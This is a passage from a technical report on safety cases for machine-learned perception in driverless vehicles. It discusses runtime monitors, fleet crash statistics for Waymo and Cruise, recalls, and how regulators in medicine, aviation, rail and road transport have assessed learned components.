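It is also unclear what could serve as the guard. A laser scanner can detect a person in front of the vehicle, but not whether that person is giving way. If it stopped the vehicle for everyone, the vehicle would lose the advantage of its learned component. If it reacted only at very short range, it might act too late unless the vehicle were moving slowly. A guard that judged the person's intention would need its own learned perception, and might misread the same raised hand.

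### When both parts fail together

Designers often try to make failures independent by using different sensors, networks or training data. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both will miss one pedestrian in 10,000. Even a small correlation between their errors makes these joint misses much more common.

| Correlation between the errors | Both sensors miss | Chance that one misses when the other has |
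|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.0×10⁻⁴ | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.1×10⁻³ | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.1×10⁻³ | 51% |

ISO 21448 allows developers to use redundancy to reduce testing, but Betschinske and colleagues stress that this works only if the redundant parts have no common failure modes or the statistical model accounts for them. Studies they review represent dependence with a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from one situation to another. Developers have to measure or justify the correlation used in that model. Betschinske and colleagues also think a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as emergency braking would usually be uneconomic.

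Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object that nobody can demonstrate independence to the level required, because failures of both parts at once are too rare to measure. There is also no strong reason to expect that much independence, since some situations are difficult for any perception system. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi. Two separately trained networks would probably both lack examples of this. Modest independence is easier to support with evidence, and it may be enough for a middle layer whose purpose is to reduce emergency stops.

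Experiments with RiskMonitor provide some direct evidence that a monitor can fail together with the system it monitors. RiskMonitor estimates the risk of a collision while a neural network plans the car's path, and it relies partly on that network's perception. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates collisions by cause. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the monitor was less likely to detect the danger when the planner had missed the object, although it still caught some of these cases. A developer who measured its performance only on all collisions together would overestimate how well it detects danger from missed objects.

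### Guards that watch for suspicious behaviour

A guard does not need to recognise pedestrians if it can recognise signs that the detector is unreliable. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor of this kind with a camera-based detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checked that any object within 30 metres that the detector had classified as a pedestrian kept a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance of someone it had been tracking.

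The guard missed 2 of 31 cases, or about 6.5%, but with so few cases the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 19%. At a 19% miss rate, the factory vehicle's component would still need about 114,000 encounters without an error. That figure assumes the factory's errors resemble those in the simulator.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule: if an object is truly a pedestrian, the detector must not call it a statue. A monitor could check this in the simulator, where the object's true class is available, but on a road it would need another way to recognise the pedestrian. Similarly, a monitor using the original rule can detect that a known pedestrian has vanished, but not that the detector never found one.

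Other guards look for inputs unlike those in the training data. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) surveys several methods. A guard can compare the activity inside a network with patterns recorded during training, measure how much several networks disagree, or use another network trained on the detector's past failures. The detector's own confidence is a poor substitute because networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images. A guard that uses the detector's internal signals may fail on the same inputs as the detector, as may the novelty detectors described earlier.

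The vehicle's response to a warning matters as much as the guard's accuracy. SMIRK's guard suppressed braking when an image looked unfamiliar, so it turned thousands of correct detections of the construction worker into misses. The factory vehicle could instead slow down for an unfamiliar person, so that a false alarm would delay the vehicle rather than endanger the worker. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which gives a two-sided 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.6% for its false-alarm rate. At 3.6%, a vehicle that meets 20 people per hour would slow down unnecessarily about once every 80 minutes.

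## Evidence from vehicles in service

Developers who test on labelled images and simulated drives have to argue that these represent real use well. A vehicle in service meets real conditions as often as they actually occur. If a fleet drives far enough, its crash rate measures how much harm the whole vehicle does compared with human drivers. Single incidents, including many that hurt nobody, can expose situations that the safety case left out or misjudged.

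### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, using police records and state estimates of mileage. The comparison covers only surface streets because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways.

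The counts below are calculated from the published differences and percentages. The intervals are based on the assumption that Waymo's crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, and they don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
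| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (85–97%) |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The figure for serious injuries is based on three crashes, and two more would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 91%. Waymo uses the same method as its peer-reviewed 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

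Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles.

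Reductions in crash rate differ by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes and depends on a human benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix benchmark. If the true benchmark were half as high, the reduction would still be 80%.

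In the insurers' results, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. A detector that often missed the car ahead, as in Salay and colleagues' example, should have raised the first rate. The low rate suggests that such misses are rare or that the rest of the car compensates for them, but crash records cannot show which.

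### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its fleet has not driven enough miles to detect a difference. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American rate. Waymo's fleet has now driven about that far, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another car died. Counting that death, the 4.74/n rule raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

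The Waymo car did nothing to cause that crash, but the national death rate includes deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless. RAND's rate also covers freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about driving decisions, but they depend on how realistically the simulation reproduces perception errors.

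### Disputes over the comparison

Robotaxi companies must report even trivial contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, while human drivers report far less. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for this, though it concedes that a national estimate may not suit its cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction relative to it would fall from 82% to 74%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no correction, so if any human crashes in those categories went unreported, Waymo's advantage would be larger than the comparisons show.

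Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. It argues that police data on human-driven vehicles leave out the same kind of crash. That makes the comparison consistent, but neither count includes a car that stops in the road and causes two others to collide.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles can distort the result in the other direction. American vehicles have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

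Koopman and Widen's objection that human statistics include old cars and drunk drivers is harder to answer. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its service's effect on current traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. In an insurance study reported in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. The effect of alcohol remains unknown, but careful drivers would need an injury crash rate 5.6 times lower than average to match Waymo's.

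The comparison with human drivers also depends on which roads are included. Waymo weights the human benchmark by where its cars drive in each city, but not by time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages. Quartz reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison supports no claim about other roads, and it omits the freeways that Waymo's cars had begun to use.

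Waymo's software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools all versions, saying that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version and that it assesses every release before deployment. Recent miles have the most weight, because at least a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Pooling can still hide a bad release. If a new version had five times Waymo's average rate of serious crashes and drove 20 million miles before the next update, it would be expected to have 1.1 serious crashes, with a 33% chance of none. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* ties illegal passing of school buses to a defect in a version that Waymo released between 20 August and 5 November 2025.

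These disputes could change the size of Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to eliminate it for injury crashes on the streets it serves. Waymo bases its claim that its cars are safe enough on its safety case, and later uses the crash rates to check that claim.

### The Cruise car and the articulated bus

Engineers have to reconstruct individual incidents to find which step of a safety argument was wrong, because they cannot tell from a crash rate. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had two incidents involving perception in San Francisco in 2023.

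In March, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus that had pulled out ahead of it. The collision happened at about 10 miles per hour and injured nobody. By Cruise's account, the car first had both sections of the bus in view and recognised that the bus could bend. The rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting the front section's movement and assumed that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the rear section slowed down. Cruise changed the software within two days and recalled 300 vehicles.

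The car could already recognise articulated buses, so requiring it to do so would not have prevented this. Engineers could have required a test with such buses, which are common in San Francisco, but the test would have exposed the fault only if the front section had disappeared from view at the right moment. A more general rule would have covered the case without anyone foreseeing it. Under this rule, the car must be able to stop before reaching any solid surface that a sensor measures in its path, whatever the software predicts. The rule needs no definition of a bus, and engineers can trace and test it. However, it would cause false alarms, because lidar can also register steam or exhaust fumes as a surface.

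### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian

In the second crash, in October, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It also misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to clear the lane. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed that response.

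Better training data might have helped the car recognise legs protruding from under it, but few developers would have thought to collect such images. A written requirement could have prevented the dragging without those images by keeping the car where it was after a collision until a remote operator had confirmed that nobody was under or beside it. To meet this requirement, the car would only need to detect that it had hit something.

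Cruise's engineers had a reason to make the car pull over after a collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. Many collisions are also trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports between vehicles or with objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A narrower rule would keep the car stopped only if it had tracked a person nearby just before the collision and could no longer account for them. The Cruise car had detected the pedestrian before the impact, so this rule might have kept it stopped.

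The mistake therefore resembles the one in the parking-brake example, where the engineers treated a foot on the pedal as proof that a driver was present. Here they let the car move off when it had not located the pedestrian. The hazard of moving a car after a collision was easy to foresee, even though the perception error was not.

In both crashes, the software lost sight or track of something and then handled it badly. The same thing happened in a Waymo crash in 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes how a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and then collided. For all three cases, engineers can require that a car not treat losing sight of a person or vehicle as evidence that they have gone, but they would still have to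 decide how long the car should wait.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June, covers 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a driver. The defect was that a car could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. The filing lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones closing a lane on 18 May.

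Waymo says the cause was prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The two causes have different remedies. Engineers can write a rule about which hazard takes priority and test it in the usual way, but they cannot fully specify what a construction zone looks like, for the same reasons that they cannot specify a pedestrian.

Twelve of the 13 events took place on two days. All the cars run the same software, so a road layout that misleads one can mislead every car that follows until the company intervenes. Seven human drivers would be less likely to all make the same mistake at the same roadworks. Treating the 13 events as independent trials would therefore overstate how much evidence they provide about the variety of construction zones.

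Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The last change is the most robust, because the car can slow down even when the software has not definitely identified a construction zone.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Waymo's second recall covers 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a comparison of injury crashes would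 not count them even if it included freeways.

### How a count in service can refute a claim

Developers can plan for evidence from vehicles in service by attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case, as UL 4600 calls for. Each indicator pairs a quantity measured in service with a limit. If the quantity exceeds the limit, the claim is probably false, even if no one has been hurt.

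Suppose a safety case claims that a car loses track of a pedestrian within 30 metres, for more than half a second, at most 10 times per million miles. The fleet drives a million miles a week. In one week, the developers count 19 such losses. If the true rate were exactly 10, the chance of 19 or more would be

P(19 or more, when 10 are expected) = 0.7%

The developers should reject the claim. If one loss in 1,000 leads to a crash, a fleet with 19 losses a week would have such a crash about once a year, but the developers can see the problem from the indicator in a week.

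They have to choose the limit in advance, because random variation will sometimes exceed a low limit even when the claim is true.

| Weekly count that triggers a review | False alarms per year if the true rate is 10 | Chance of a review in any week if the true rate is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 | 84% |
| 19 | 0.4 | 62% |
| 21 | 0.08 | 44% |

A low limit triggers more reviews, which is a small burden if an engineer only has to look at recordings but a large one if the fleet has to come off the road.

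Developers also have to find the cases where the car failed to detect a pedestrian. If the car detects the pedestrian again after a gap, software can find the gap in the recording. But a pedestrian the car never detected leaves no gap, so developers also need independent sources, such as a second sensor, human reviewers or reports from the public.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows the value of outside reports. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated its software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars then outperformed human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations came after it.

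These counts refute a claim that the cars no longer pass stopped school buses, but they cannot alone refute the claim about human drivers, which depends on how often human drivers pass stopped buses and how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet. An indicator also needs a denominator, such as miles driven, to measure improvement. The 13 freeway incidents before the June remedy and the 11 in the autumn might reflect the same rate, or a much lower autumn rate over many more freeway miles.

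### Many rare hazards

Companies usually respond to an incident by finding and fixing its cause. How much risk this removes depends on how the remaining risk is distributed across hazards. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Koopman warned that a vehicle's remaining risk may come from a very large number of hazards, each so rare that the fleet will probably never encounter most of them in testing.

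Suppose a fleet has 10 dangerous events per 100 million miles, and its developers perfectly repair each hazard the first time it occurs. If hazard i occurs at rate λᵢ, the chance that it has not yet appeared after T miles is e^(−λᵢT), so the expected remaining risk is

sum over all hazards of λᵢ × e^(−λᵢT)

| | 10 hazards | 10,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each hazard | 1 per 100 million miles | 1 per 100 billion miles |
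| Dangerous events per 100 million miles at the start | 10 | 10 |
| After 100 million miles of repairs | 3.7 | 9.99 |
| After a billion miles of repairs | less than 0.001 | 9.9 |

In the second fleet, the developers would repair about 100 hazards over a billion miles, but the risk would fall by only 1%. The number of repairs would make the improvement look larger than it was. Littlewood and Strigini's data on conventional software showed a milder form of the same pattern.

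Developers can estimate which fleet they have by logging events for a while without repairing their causes. The Good–Turing estimator divides the number of hazards seen exactly once by the distance driven to estimate the rate of hazards that have not yet appeared. Over 100 million miles, the first fleet would have about four hazards seen exactly once, and the second about ten. Nobody would knowingly leave a deadly hazard unrepaired to improve an estimate, so developers would have to apply the method to minor events or past recordings.

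In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that without the repair, a collision like the one in October 2023, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the chance of encountering this hazard by then was between 5% and 39%. Cruise may have been unlucky, or there may have been many hazards this rare. If there were 20 that each occurred once in 100 million miles, the fleet should have expected to encounter one of them in the distance it had driven.

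Waymo's recalls are mixed evidence for a heavy tail of rare hazards. American Bazaar (2026) lists collisions with gates, chains and a telephone pole, illegal driving around school buses, and problems with flooded roads and construction zones. A heavy tail would produce this variety. But school buses and closed lanes caused trouble again after Waymo had changed the software, so those hazards are common enough to recur within months, and Waymo had difficulty fixing them. In the flood recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down without stopping, so even correct perception did not prevent the hazard.

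It also depends on what counts as one hazard. Ramp closure signs, cones across a lane and a police roadblock could be three hazards or one. Training the network on more pictures of cones may remove only the hazard engineers have seen, whereas making the car slow down whenever it cannot interpret the road ahead may reduce many hazards, including some that nobody has met. The table's pessimistic results apply to repairs that remove only a hazard already seen.

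Waymo argues that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they constantly meet situations that are rare for any one driver, and that their crash rates could not be so low if they handled those situations badly. The argument holds for total risk. Average risk can be low even with a heavy tail of rare hazards, and 95% fewer serious crashes is valuable however the remaining crashes are distributed. But a heavy tail slows further improvement and makes moving to new roads risky, because those roads may have a different set of rare hazards.

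### Releasing in stages

Most developers expand gradually. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It starts with trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads. Supporters say each stage gathers evidence that no test can supply. Critics reply that the company is exposing people to a system it has not yet proved safe.

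Supporters can point out that a small stage limits the harm even if the claim is false. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark. By the 3/n rule, a new fleet needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse. If its cars had serious crashes ten times as often as human drivers, the first would happen after about half a million miles on average, and the company could stop. Human drivers also continue to crash while a release is delayed. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled several release dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

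Critics can accept this arithmetic and still object that the risk falls on people who, unlike the passengers, did not choose a driverless car, such as the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged and the workers behind the cones. The company decides when to expand and profits from it, so it has an incentive to overstate how much safety a short record without serious crashes demonstrates. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has driven a million miles without a serious crash only a 9% chance of driving another 10 million without one.

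RAND's conclusion also requires the released cars to be at least slightly safer than human drivers, which is still in dispute during the first stages. A heavy tail weakens another common argument for early release, that experience will quickly make the cars safer. The fleet would still provide evidence about its overall risk, but fixing the problems it encountered would reduce that risk only slowly.

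Waymo's freeway service provides evidence for both sides. Its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes without hurting anyone, and the company withdrew them each time, so this stage of deployment exposed a false claim with little harm. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the state's view that driving into zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present" was an imminent hazard. The absence of injuries may have been partly luck. Waymo had also resumed the service nine days after it began installing the remedy, too short a time to test a claim about rare events on the road.

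Staged release is easiest to defend when the developer writes down, before each stage, the claim that stage will test and the number of incidents that would end it. This leaves the developer less room to reinterpret a bad result and lets outsiders check whether it stopped when it said it would. Other road users still have not consented, and statistics are not a substitute for their consent.

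## What regulators and certifiers have accepted

Developers write their own safety cases, so it helps to know which arguments have convinced assessors who could refuse the product. An approval shows what kind of evidence an assessor considered sufficient, but it does not prove that the argument is sound, since officials also accepted the Nimrod's safety case. The clearest example for learned perception comes from medicine.

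### A trial of a retinal scanner

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which uses photographs of a patient's retinas to decide whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor has to check its decision. IDx-DR was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

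Abràmoff and colleagues published the deciding trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites. Clinic staff took a standard training course and then photographed each patient's retinas for IDx-DR. Certified photographers then took wider images and depth scans of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre graded them. The researchers used these grades as the correct answers. They had set the pass marks before the trial.

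| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the system identified) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (the share of patients without it whom the system cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Sensitivity is the same measure as a pedestrian detector's recall. Both results exceeded their pass marks, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85% because only 198 of the patients with usable results had the disease. The system could not produce a result for about 4% of patients.

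IDx-DR therefore missed about one in eight patients who had the disease, roughly 25,000 times the error rate allowed for the driverless factory vehicle. The FDA could still accept the device because American law requires the agency to weigh a device's probable benefits against its probable risks. The disease usually progresses slowly, a patient whom the system misses can be tested again a year later, and many people with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined. The second test may miss some of the same patients, though, because whatever hid the disease in the first photograph may hide it again.

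This was a direct argument about risk. The developers had built separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, but the decision depended on how the whole system performed on a sample of the intended patients.

Most later medical-imaging systems have instead reached the American market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. This resembles the reference-system route in railway law. A 2022 law also lets makers agree a change control plan with the FDA in advance. The plan lists the changes they may make to a model and the tests each new version must pass, so they can retrain within those limits without a new application. This eases the problem that test results apply only to the version tested, provided makers test each version on fresh data.

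### Why a car cannot take the same test

| | Retinal examination | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one trial | One patient | A frame, an encounter or an hour, depending on the argument |
| Source of the correct answer | Specialists with better images than the system has | Usually annotators looking at the same images |
| Conditions | One type of camera, a trained operator and a patient who sits still | Any street in the operational design domain |
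| Effect of an output on the next input | None | Braking or not braking changes what the camera records next |
| If the image is unusable | The clinic refers the patient | The car is still moving |
| Time to correct a miss | Often months | Seconds at most |

The size of the trial depends most on the tolerable error rate. With 198 diseased patients, researchers could estimate a miss rate of 13% to within about five percentage points. The factory vehicle's tolerable error rate is far lower, so its trial needs 600,000 encounters without an error.

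The trial also had to show only that IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy. If one person in 1,000 has some other rare eye disease, there is a 41% chance that a sample of 900 includes nobody with it, but that gap does not undermine so narrow a claim. A safety claim for a car cannot be this narrow, because the car has to avoid hitting even things that were absent from its trial.

### Aviation and traceable data

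The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to preserve as much of the conventional approach as possible. Its "learning assurance", set out in guidance that it last revised in 2024, turns the V-model into a W by adding a second V for data and training:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component from those for the aircraft system, and describe the conditions in which the component has to work.
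2. They turn these into requirements for the data, such as the range of weather, sun angles and distances that the images must cover, and check the data against them.
3. They train the model, then verify it on data that they kept separate.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not degraded its performance.
5. They test the component within the complete system against the original requirements.

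If an aircraft must be able to land at dusk, an assessor of its runway-detection network could trace that requirement to a requirement for dusk images, then to the images and the network's test results on them. The assessor does not have to trace it to anything inside the network. EASA also asks applicants for a quantified guarantee of generalisation, which limits how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data it was trained on. The guarantee holds only if the new data come from the same source, so the applicant still has to justify its description of the operating conditions.

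EASA tried the method with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in a 2020 joint research project on a camera-based landing aid, but did not certify the product. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on draft rules based on its guidance. The matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft then, after several delays. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing it together, and intend it to do for learned components what DO-178C does for ordinary software.

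An aircraft system developed under learning assurance must still meet the usual limits on dangerous failures, down to 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic ones. Since no test of a network can demonstrate that rate, designers must ensure that a wrong output cannot cause a catastrophe by itself.

### Railways, nuclear sites and factories

Railway law allows explicit risk estimation, as described earlier, so the operator of a driverless train could argue directly that the risk from its obstacle detector is acceptable, but that argument is difficult to build. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, conclude that traditional approaches do not transfer directly to learned perception. They propose measures for both the learned component and the system around it, and want engineers to use the safety argument to guide design decisions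 from the start. The discussion they review is still in progress. The German research project safe.trAIn has tried to develop a safety argument of this kind for a driverless regional train.

Driving a train is easier than driving a car in that a train can only follow the track, but a train needs far more room to stop. Braking from 100 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 550 metres, so a human driver who notices a person 300 metres ahead cannot stop in time. A detector could match human drivers and still prevent few collisions, so "as good as a driver" may be an undemanding criterion on a railway.

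British nuclear regulation also allows a direct argument. A site's operator writes a safety case and must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, finds the same obstacles as in other fields: nobody fully specifies the expected behaviour, and testing has limits. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its human operators, before the learned component. The report concentrates on uses where the surrounding system can tolerate the component's unreliability.

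That is often possible at a nuclear site. For example, software that looks for anomalies in inspection images, one of the uses Adelard lists, can leave the final judgement to an inspector who has time to look again. But if a model continues to learn in service, its developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour was safe, which Adelard expects to be infeasible in most cases. The closest thing to a test application is a 2023 project in which Adelard wrote example safety cases for the regulator to examine.

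The factory vehicle would come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain that an independent organisation called a notified body will have to assess safety components that use machine learning. They propose that manufacturers submit a safety case with measurable claims and monitor each claim in service. For example, an indicator might flag when the vehicle misses a person in five consecutive frames.

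But Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies have not yet accepted any systematic method for assessing such components, and warn that there may be too few qualified bodies. So the vehicle's developers cannot know in advance whether an assessor will accept the argument that leads to 5×10⁻⁶.

### Rules for automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 was the first international regulation for cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It sets exact requirements, and the manufacturer must also show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and runs tests.

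One of the exact requirements covers a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the assumed braking and 0.35 seconds is the delay before it takes effect. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car must cope if the collision is more than 1.18 seconds away, which means a gap of about 12 metres. A test engineer can check this without a definition of what a vehicle looks like. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority used the regulation to approve a Mercedes-Benz system for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

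City driving involves too many situations to cover with a list of such formulas. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle rules, with a vote planned for June. The draft relies more on a safety case, alongside an audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in service.

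Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the acceptance criterion into law. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than average drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The government planned pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet say what evidence will satisfy the principles.

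American manufacturers do not need federal approval before selling a car. They self-certify that it meets federal standards, none of which tests how well a car drives itself. NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. A company can write a direct risk argument, but no federal rule requires it to submit one.

NHTSA now wants to test directly how automated vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" these vehicles need, then develop tests for them. The agency hopes to finish before the end of President Trump's term. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

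Testing the vehicle's behaviour would restore traceability at that level. A requirement to stop for a school bus leads to a test with a school bus, and everyone can agree on the result. Such tests would set a useful minimum, but they would not show whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The Cruise car that hit an articulated bus might well have passed a test with that kind of bus.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

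In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets while the driver watches and remains responsible. Tesla trains a neural network to imitate good human driving. *Article 39*, Tesla's published evidence file, says this makes the system "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations".

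Tesla therefore asked for five exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows them for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. The exemptions would let the system start manoeuvres itself without asking for hands on the wheel, both on and off motorways, and continue to do so even after warning an inattentive driver. They would also let it corner harder than the rules permit and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match other traffic. Compliance with a requirement cannot show that a car is safe if the manufacturer has asked to be exempt from it, so the approval has to depend on a comparison of risk.

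RDW gives its reasons in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Over more than 18 months, it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own on tracks and public roads, in over 3,000 hours of testing. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. It checked how Tesla had collected the driving data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. RDW requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. In June, it said that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents".

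This process is serious and goes beyond American law's requirements before a sale. But RDW did not publish the test results, the collision rates or the limit the system had to meet. It says the law requires it to protect manufacturers' confidential information.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions within a week of the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC asked for evidence that the system makes roads safer than the automatic braking and lane-keeping that EU law already requires. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night, how well the system detects a driver holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed drivers' tendency to rely on the system too much.

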